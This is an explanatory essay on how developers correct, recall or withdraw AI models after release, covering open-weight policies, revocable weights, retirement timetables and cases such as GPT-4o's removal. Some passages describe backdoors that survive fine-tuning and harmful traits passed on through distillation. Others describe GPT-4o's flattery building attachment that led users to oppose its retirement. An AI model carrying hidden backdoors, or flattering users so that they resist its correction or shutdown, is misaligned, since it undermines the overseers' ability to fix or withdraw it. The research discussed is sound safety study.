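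The decision to publish depends on outside conditions as well as on the model. If security teams have already used a hosted version to find and repair the flaws it can detect, publishing the weights leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might therefore be acceptable later, without any change to its weights. The company admits that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that every extension of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It adds that the stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be preparing for models that newer ones have already overtaken.

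Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests on Inkling, carried out a worst-case retraining study like OpenAI's, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI, for example, tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, while Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing danger easier to exploit, for instance because people can customise it easily or use it with images and sound. This was a fairly easy case because Inkling was not among the most capable models. The approach would be harder to follow with a model that was clearly ahead of every published one, because the company would have to hold back a product that its competitors might soon match.

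DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a more formal policy on 3 December 2026. The document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though social media users had saved copies. The policy reaffirms DeepSeek's commitment to open weights and treats publication and hosted access as separate decisions. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek would test it without the filters that run on its servers, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

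In each area the model goes into one of three tiers. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of them.

| Tier | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analysis against "red lines", strict mitigation, tests without filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
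| L3 | Level with or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek's red lines are outcomes it considers unacceptable, taken from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis covers who might use the model for harm, in what setting, and which of its abilities would help them. For L2 models, DeepSeek's policy is also to prefer mitigations that keep working after release, and the company must consider a staged release.

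The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change when other models are released. Suppose the best open model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the best hosted model solves 80%. A new DeepSeek model that solves 70% falls into L2. If a competitor then releases an open model that solves 75%, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only routine assessment. This is somewhat reasonable, because the competitor has already made the ability public. But small increases could add up here too. The policy partly guards against this by requiring DeepSeek to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

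DeepSeek would also be assessing its own models. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts if necessary. DeepSeek has to document the safety margin for an L3 model only internally, so outsiders could not check whether it was adequate. But DeepSeek did commission Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model independently, and the results came out in November, as 程 reports.

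DeepSeek also promises in the policy to follow public reports and research about its published models and to accept complaints. This would help the company discover a wrong assessment and do better with the next model, but it would not help recall the faulty one.

### Weights that need a key

Revocable weights would give the developer a way to act after release. The developer would distribute the model in encrypted form, so that anyone could store a copy but nobody could run it without a key. To get the key, a user would need an approved chip with an area of protected memory that even the owner of the computer cannot read. The scheme would work as follows:

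1. The chip proves to the developer's server that it is genuine and is running approved software. It does so with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The server sends the key in a form that only that chip can unlock.
3. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model there.
4. The key expires after a set period, and the chip has to ask for a new one.

To recall the model, the developer would stop issuing keys. The speed of the recall would depend on how long each key lasts. If keys last 30 days and users renew them on different dates, about a third of the copies would stop working after 10 days and all of them after 30. One-hour keys would shorten the recall to an hour, but every user would need a constant connection to the developer, and a fault in the developer's server would stop the model everywhere. The chip would also need a clock that its owner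 cannot turn back.

The scheme fails if an attacker extracts the weights from even one chip, because the attacker could then publish them as an ordinary file. The developer would be unable to recall the model, as Meta was with LLaMA. Skilled attackers have broken protected memory in earlier generations of chips, usually with physical access to the machine, which a chip's owner always has. Users could also train another model on the protected model's answers, and that new model would need no key.

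Parts of this technology are already in commercial use. Nvidia has built protected memory and remote checks into its data centre chips since the H100, and cloud companies offer these features to customers who want to hide their data from the company that runs the servers. But the published models Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 all came as plain files that run without anyone's permission. Revocable weights have no track record at anything like that scale.

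They would also remove much of what people value in open weights. Users could not freely inspect or retrain a model that runs only in sealed memory, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. An expiring key would bring back the foreign off switch that worried Europeans after the Fable 5 shutdown.

The scheme is better suited to closed models that a developer installs on a customer's own servers, but some customers would refuse it. The US Department of War, which feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, is unlikely to accept a model that stops working unless Anthropic keeps renewing the key.

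## How far a fix reaches into products and derived models

Suppose a developer discovers that its model writes insecure code. When asked for a login page, the model writes one that stores passwords in a form any thief could read. The developer retrains the model to fix this and has a new version ready. But many people use the model outside the developer's own app, so someone else has to replace the old version for them, which is sometimes impossible.

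### The developer's app and pinned versions

In the developer's own app, the fix arrives with the user's next message. Businesses that build on a model through an API specify it by name. They can use an alias that updates automatically, such as those Google Cloud offers for the latest stable version in a model family, or a fixed name that always refers to the same version. Many businesses choose a fixed name, which is called pinning, because they have tested their product with one version and a new one may answer differently. Pinning can protect them from a bad update. A company that had pinned the November 2024 version of GPT-4o never received the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users too much. But in the password example, a pinned customer keeps producing insecure login pages until it changes the name in its own software or the developer retires the old version.

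A fix outside the weights can reach even customers who request a model by its fixed name. Anthropic put its new classifier around Fable 5 on the server, so those customers got the classifier too. This is a good reason to start with a filter, even a crude one, and replace the weights later.

Developers eventually force pinned customers to move by retiring old versions, usually after a notice period.

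| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | They fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | Varies; 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | For some models, Google sends them to a newer model |

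These periods apply to routine retirements. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and the Fable 5 shutdown showed that a developer can cut off a pinned version in an evening. But when a fault seems too minor for an emergency, the old version can stay in use for months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the original Fable 5 as active until at least June 2027, although the company has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2.

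Google's rerouting reaches customers who have pinned their product to a specific model version, even if they ignore every notice. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, the customer's product may stop working properly after the switch. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google warned customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro that its replacement handles calls to outside software differently and no longer accepts some settings. A customer whose requests fail notices at once and has to choose a new model, whereas a rerouted product may keep running with subtle errors that nobody looks for.

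Some customers have trained a hosted model further on their own examples. OpenAI retires these fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. If OpenAI repairs the original model instead, the customer has to repeat the training on the repaired model to get the fix. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's self-serve customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs, though they can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until the underlying ones retire. A self-serve customer whose fine-tuned model is faulty will then be unable to rebuild it on OpenAI's platform, and will have to keep it as it is or give it up.

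### Cloud resellers

Cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models often set their own timetables for retiring them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Standard deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud were due to run until 31 March, according to an answer Patel (2026) received on Microsoft's support site. OpenAI's own API will serve two 2024 versions of the model until 14 January 2027, eleven months after its removal from ChatGPT.

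Amazon's Bedrock gives customers either 45 days or six months to stop using a model, depending on which model it is. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says that Bedrock does not move customers to a newer version automatically, and that a customer can keep access after the end date by arranging it privately with the model's developer. For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* adds that a version may be being phased out in one region while fully active in another. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception because it follows OpenAI's own retirement terms on Bedrock, including one that allows a faster timetable for safety. A developer could ask every reseller to accept that term before handing over a model, which is the kind of preparation O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

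When a developer's model is sold through a reseller, the reseller knows who the customers are, but the developer may not be able to contact them. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API and tells those on cloud platforms to look up the retirement dates. Even customers who know the date can have trouble finding a suitable replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a company that runs a family wellness app wrote that it wanted to leave Gemini 2.5 Flash before Google's deadline but had to process its data in Canada. The recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, the European Union or an unspecified location worldwide.

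### The FoloToy teddy bear

Consumer products put another company between the developer and the user. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which reported disturbing conversations in tests of toys with built-in chatbots. Some of the worst involved Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used GPT-4o by default. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reported that with a little prompting the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked the user, supposedly a child, which would be the most fun to explore.

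OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access a day after the report appeared, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told reporters that FoloToy had broken its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit. Unlike an ordinary toy recall, the suspension could remotely affect bears that families already owned as well as unsold ones, because the bear has to contact the servers running GPT-4o for every reply.

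But because the bear gets its answers over the internet, its maker can also switch it to another company's model. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that Kumma was soon available again at the same price, and that FoloToy's website now named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as the source of its chatbot. FoloToy then announced that it was resuming sales after "a full week of rigorous review". Landymore found that the web portal where owners choose the bear's model offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which suggests that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, though neither company would confirm it.

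The correction seems to have fixed the faults that PIRG had reported. When the group tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches. The suspension alone could not have achieved this. PIRG had also tested the bear with a model from the French company Mistral, and that version told the supposed child where to find knives and pills and how to light a match. FoloToy had to fix its own product, whichever model it used, and losing its main supplier just before Christmas gave it a strong reason to do so.

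OpenAI acted after PIRG named the toy, and it may not know what most of its customers are building. In March 2026 PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models, though OpenAI considers those models unsuitable for young children. In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa reports that a toymaker needs only an email address and a credit card to get access, and that PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes.

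### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

The developer of an open-weight model can't suspend anyone's access to it, and may not know about all the models derived from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of the smaller trees starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derived models in several generations. People made 18 of these directly from IBM's file, 5 by further training and 13 by compression. The other 128 all descend from two of the 18.

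If IBM repaired Granite, all 18 of those people would have to notice the change and rebuild their versions. The makers of the 128 would have to wait for two of those 18 or start again from IBM's file, so one person who has lost interest in an old project can delay dozens of others.

Derived models also account for a lot of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to models fine-tuned from another model, 16% to models given more pretraining, and 4% to compressed models. In a further breakdown, models at least two steps from the original account for 7% of downloads. Repairing only the original files would therefore miss about 41% of downloads, even if everyone downloaded a fresh copy.

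Tracing these models depends on the people who upload them. The study by Laufer and colleagues links models using labels in which uploaders name the parent model, so a model without a label is missing from its parent's tree, along with any models derived from it. A derived model's description is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derived models have descriptions whose wording suggests a program generated them. Someone who reads that IBM has found a fault in Granite may not be able to tell from their own model's description that it came from Granite.

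Licences also change when one model is derived from another. Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, the licence differed in 15%, usually because the derived model had a looser one. For example, models derived from those under Google's Gemma licence are most often labelled Apache or MIT. Google requires people who pass on Gemma or its derivatives to include its terms. A user who sees only "MIT" doesn't find out that Google has terms, let alone that it may want the model corrected.

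Knowing that a model was derived from a faulty one doesn't establish that it has the fault. Experiments with deliberately planted faults show that some survive extensive retraining. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a network to recognise American traffic signs and hid a backdoor in it, so that a small sticker on a sign made the network misread it. They then retrained part of the network to recognise Swedish signs. Someone doing such retraining would have no reason to know about the sticker, but it still reduced the new network's accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) found that backdoors in language models could also survive fine-tuning.

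Attackers design backdoors to last, so these results don't show how often ordinary faults would persist. The password habit would probably survive in a model fine-tuned to write poetry, since nothing in the poems would correct it. It might vanish from a model fine-tuned on well-reviewed security code, so each derived model needs its own test. Compressed models are more predictable, because compression only rounds the weights and is meant to preserve what the model does. They are also the easiest to repair, since rerunning the same compression on the new version takes hours or less.

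### Carrying a repair over to a derived model

Retraining every derived model would be expensive, so researchers have looked for a way to transplant the change. A repair by training shifts the original model's weights. One can record the shift and add it to a derived model:

repaired derived model = derived model + (repaired original − faulty original)

Suppose a weight in the original model is 0.50. A hospital's fine-tuning raised it to 0.58 in the hospital's version, and the developer's repair lowered it to 0.47 in the original. The hospital would apply the same change of −0.03 to its own weight, giving 0.55. Doing this for billions of other weights takes minutes and requires neither side's training data.

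In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues took language models that fine-tuning had made less safe and added back a shift in the weights that represented safe behaviour. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned through a small set of extra weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights. The models kept most of their skill at the task they had been fine-tuned for.

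The method can also carry fine-tuning from an old version of a model to a new one. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-Tuning Transfer* (2025), Pin-Jie Lin and colleagues took the weight changes that had turned Meta's base Llama 3.0 8B into an instruction-following model and added them to the base Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 10.7 percentage points without further training, and the result beat Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1.

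These results are encouraging, but the method has firm limits. Both models must have the same structure, and the new version must have been trained from the old one's weights. If the developer trained the new version from scratch, a weight in one has no counterpart in the other, and adding the shift produces nonsense. Lin and colleagues found that transfer worked best between versions whose weights were closely related. The two shifts can also interfere with each other, for instance if the hospital's fine-tuning depended on the behaviour that the repair removes. After the first repair, 5.1% of answers were still harmful, so somebody has to test each repaired model. A developer could publish the shift as a download, but whoever holds the derived model has to apply it.

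### Models on devices

A model on a phone or laptop may be easy or almost impossible to update, depending on who put it there. Chrome updates Gemini Nano automatically. If an app contains its own model, the app's maker has to release an update and the user's device has to install it. Open weights on a laptop stay the same until the laptop's owner downloads a new file.

Automatically replacing a model can break what others have built on it. When Apple opened the language model on its devices to outside developers in 2025, it let them add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one app. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so the app's developer has to train a new one whenever Apple changes the model. Even after Apple installs a repair on the device, an app with an adapter doesn't benefit until its developer has done this.

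Manufacturers also stop sending updates to devices after some years, and machines in factories or clinics may never connect to the internet. The model on such a device stays as it was after its last update.

### Models trained on the answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It is an inexpensive way to make a small model more capable. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model, to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. If R1's answers had contained insecure login pages, the students would have learned to write them too. Repairing R1 afterwards would not change the students, because they have their own weights and run independently of it.

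Removing the known bad examples and retraining the student model may not be enough to correct a fault it learned from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies also passed through innocent-looking numbers. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, so it wouldn't explain a fault that passes from one company's model to a rival's. But a developer who distils its own old model into a new one can't rely on reading through the data to catch inherited faults.

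Nobody keeps a good record of which models were trained on another model's outputs. The family trees on Hugging Face include fine-tuning, compression, merging and adapters, but have no separate link for this kind of training, known as distillation. A company that distilled a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use also has a strong reason not to disclose it. The transplant method doesn't help either, because a distilled model often has a different structure from the original. The original model's developer can at most publish an exact description of the fault so that anyone can test for it.

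### Text and code already written

The login pages that the faulty model wrote stay in use whatever happens to the model, as does the code that Stripe got from Fable 5. The developer may be able to identify some of the affected customers if it kept logs. With a 30-day limit like the one Anthropic set for Fable 5, it might have no logs left to search if a fault is discovered after six months. Programmers seldom record which model wrote which function.

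Code is still easier to correct than most of what a model produces, because the fault has a recognisable pattern. A security scanner can search for that pattern in any program, whether a person or a model wrote it, and the repaired model could help with the search. Bad medical advice that someone has already followed leaves no such pattern to search for.

### Adding up the channels

In this invented example of how these channels combine, a developer replaces the weights of its faulty model on day one and retires the old version after six months. The shares of use below cover the model and everything derived from it.

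| Channel | Share of all use | Reached after one week | Reached after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| API customers using an alias | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| API customers pinned to the old version | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloud resellers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Devices with automatic updates | 10% | 70% | 95% |
| Downloaded, fine-tuned and compressed copies | 10% | 0% | 10% |
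| Models trained on the answers | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reach of the fix** | | **62%** | **84.5%** |

The total reach is the sum of each channel's share of use multiplied by the fraction of that use the fix has reached. After a week that is 40 + 10 + 5 + 7 = 62%. A filter on the developer's servers would also have covered the pinned customers in the first week, raising the reach to 77%. Downloaded copies and distilled models account for 14 of the 15.5 percentage points still unreached after six months, and waiting longer would do little to reach them.

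The result depends heavily on these shares. If a company only hosts its model and its customers mostly use its app, a fix could reach more than 95% within days. The fix might never reach more than a third if the company mainly publishes weights.

Defenders of releasing models and correcting them later can fairly reply that physical products are much harder to correct. The owner of a faulty toaster has to hear about the recall, recognise the model number and send the toaster back. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day and required nothing from users. Carmakers have begun to fix some faults similarly, with over-the-air updates. The reply is right for hosted models and well-maintained devices, which probably account for most use of the leading closed models. It has less force for deliberate misuse, because people who want to misuse a model can switch to downloaded copies.

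When a developer controls a model centrally, new faults also reach users as fast as fixes do. OpenAI used the same servers to release and later withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

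## Whether users and institutions can give up a model

A developer that controls every copy of a model may still be unable to withdraw it if too many people rely on it, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. We can check this prediction against four cases since 2023 in which somebody withdrew a model that people were using. Dependence clearly reversed only one of these decisions, and only for six months.

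These cases probably make withdrawal look easier than it is, because they include only attempted withdrawals. A company that kept a faulty model online for fear of upsetting its customers would be unlikely to announce it. In every case, users could also switch to another AI model.

| Case | Notice | Disruption | Substitutes | Did the decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Interrupted work, grief, protests | GPT-5 | No, OpenAI reversed it within days |
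| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | More protests | GPT-5.2 | Yes |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | 180 days | Retraining and recertification; no independent measurement | ChatGPT, Grok | Yes, but it ran past the deadline |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Failed requests; no published losses | Opus 4.8, competitors' models | Yes, until the government lifted its order |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | Conflicting estimates | Other AI tools, ways around the block | Yes, for about a month |

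### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described practical dependence. These users had learned the model's quirks and organised their work around them, and one creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. About 27% described an emotional attachment, and some users mourned a companion they had named. Japanese users reacted similarly. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who cried all morning and asked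 for the earlier model back.

Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a vocal group rather than ChatGPT's users in general. They do suggest that people objected to the way OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts.

OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said some users had needed more time in August 2025 to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that share applied to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in spring 2025,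 it would be 500,000 people. The share was higher among paying customers, the only ones who could still choose the model.

This time the protest was bigger, but OpenAI did not give in. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working with it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, in March the company also retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had improved in response to users who liked GPT-4o.

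The second attempt probably succeeded because most people had already moved. But OpenAI had also given notice and improved the substitutes, and it is unclear from this case how much each factor mattered. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some users' efforts to keep the model shortly before its retirement. They could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but not the exact version they knew. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the latest ChatGPT version from the API on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version left dated from November 2024.

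GPT-4o's appeal was hard to separate from its best-known fault, flattery. Users who enjoy a model's constant agreement are unlikely to report it as a fault and may oppose a fix, whereas few would campaign to keep a model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and who considered this attachment a safety problem in itself.

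OpenAI also used a milder correction. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The switching applied to the conversations that worried OpenAI most and left GPT-4o available for the rest. Users complained about the switching too, and such interventions were the main subject of about 8% of the posts that Wu could classify.

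The August reversal is weak evidence about what would happen with a dangerous model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch, so it could restore the model without admitting that it was bringing back a danger. OpenAI would have found this much harder if it had told users that GPT-4o could help someone make a weapon.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of War depended on Claude for practical work. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports that Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025 and that Claude became the first AI model approved for classified networks. The department gave up Claude against Anthropic's wishes, after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude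 Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department had 180 days from 6 March 2026 to remove the company's products.

Many users expected the switch from Claude to go badly. Besides the 18-month estimate in Capacity's headline, Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users were stalling and that others planned to return to Claude once the dispute was over. One IT contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The department also has to recertify the systems it changes, which one contractor expected to take months.

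*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the government had ordered agencies to phase it out. This did not necessarily break the order, since President Trump had given the military six months to stop using the model (Fortune, 2026). But the wartime use suggests why the government allowed that long for a product it had labelled a security risk.

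The 180 days ended on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses to find targets, had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports his view that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that in October Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations.

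Both the warnings and the reassurances came from people with a stake in the matter. People who liked Claude had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, while Michael was defending his department's policy and Sankar was defending his company's work. No outsider has published a measurement of the work lost. The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that the department needed a little over six months for nearly all of its classified work, about a third of the longest forecast.

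The lawsuits did not stop the removal. In August a federal judge in California called the department's treatment of Anthropic "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude from military contracts (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The three judges had split two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Even if Anthropic wins, the department does not have to use Claude again.

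A large institution that stops using a model within six months has moved quickly, but that is very slow if the model has a dangerous fault. If someone had discovered in March that Claude misidentified targets, the department would have had to choose between using a faulty model for months and losing it abruptly in the middle of a war.

### Customers during the Fable 5 suspension

The customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 got no warning. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, but Anthropic did not redirect their requests to it. A business whose product called Fable 5 by name therefore had to change its software before the product would work again.

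Neither Anthropic nor its customers seem to have published figures for lost work or revenue. Some disruption continued after the model came back, because its safeguards had changed. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) advised businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so the case provides little evidence about users who depend heavily on a model. Most customers had been doing the same work with another model the week before, and Anthropic left all its other models running. A harder test would have been to take away Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for 18 days, after businesses had spent months building products on them.

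### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on it over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country for about a month. Programmers in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT, which gave economists an unusual chance to measure what happens when people suddenly lose an AI system.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. They assumed that without the ban, output in Italy would have changed as it did elsewhere. They estimated that output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

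The same study found a rise in the use of tools for getting around the block, such as Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The recovery may therefore have happened because programmers learned to work without ChatGPT or because they regained access to it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later reached a rather different result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more data, covering the daily output of more than 36,000 people. For a short time after the ban, less experienced users in Italy produced more and better code than before, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on wrong answers from ChatGPT, though output data can't establish this. The 2024 paper supersedes the earlier one, so the 50% fall is a poor estimate of the ban's effect.

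Another group of researchers used share prices to study the ban. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) presents their results as evidence that the ban hurt Italian businesses. Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what companies lost.

The Italian case is the oldest of the four and the least useful guide to 2026, when AI does far more of people's work. But it shows that blocking a hosted model in one country has limited reach when the developer keeps running it elsewhere.

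### What it costs to switch

Companies routinely retire old models, which provides much more data than these four cases. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that programmers made to their code when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. Not all of these programs had been broken for that long, since some were not in active use. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to a working product.

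Most of the changes were small. A program that only sends prompts to a model typically needed six new lines of code. A program built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700, because its owner had to start again from a different base model. So most of these programs stopped working because nobody had made a small change in time. In about 8% of cases, the program failed silently. One tool for identifying dog breeds, for example, returned "Golden Retriever" for every input.

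Longer notice seems to help. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, and only 13% of programmers who used it moved late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and 89% moved late. The benefit of intermediate periods is unclear. In four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, 59% to 97% of changes were late, before Kim corrected for irrelevant entries. Kim studied public code, which includes many small projects, and could not see programs whose owners gave up. Still, a developer that withdraws a model in an emergency gives no notice, and should expect many of its customers' products to fail and stay broken for weeks.

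People who lose a model usually stay with its provider. Only 8% of the programmers in Kim's sample who named a new model had switched providers. Businesses behave similarly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of corporate teams had switched providers within a year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

Technical difficulty can't fully explain this loyalty. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily send requests to models from many companies, closed models handled about 80% of the text from May to September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, although open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites these figures and notes another obstacle: users' chat histories, and the personalisation built on them, do not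 move easily between providers. But a large enough saving can overcome such obstacles. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

Many users already have a substitute. In a survey of 237 people reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% had used at least two AI models in the previous six months, and 53% had used three or more. Companies can also send their requests through a gateway, software that connects one product to several providers. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), gateways are likely to reduce dependence on a single provider, unless a company has fine-tuned a model or built its product around that model's particular features. However, a gateway does not guarantee a quick response. Kim found that programs with a gateway needed only small repairs but were about as likely to be late as programs without one.

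### Dependence on one model and dependence on AI

All this evidence concerns dependence on a particular model, which is much less serious when there is a good substitute. In 2026 there are usually several. The Pentagon, for example, now uses several models. Michael thought that relying on one had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind.

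Adding suppliers does not reduce dependence on AI in general. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, it was expanding its use of AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a piece of work into the office until they have run it through AI at least once. After a few years of this, the office could probably lose any one model without much trouble, but it might have few people left who could do the work without AI.

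Having several suppliers can increase a company's dependence on AI as a whole. A company that knows its only AI supplier might fail has a good reason to keep some staff who can do the job without AI. If it signs contracts with three suppliers, that reason weakens and the staff start to look like an unnecessary expense.

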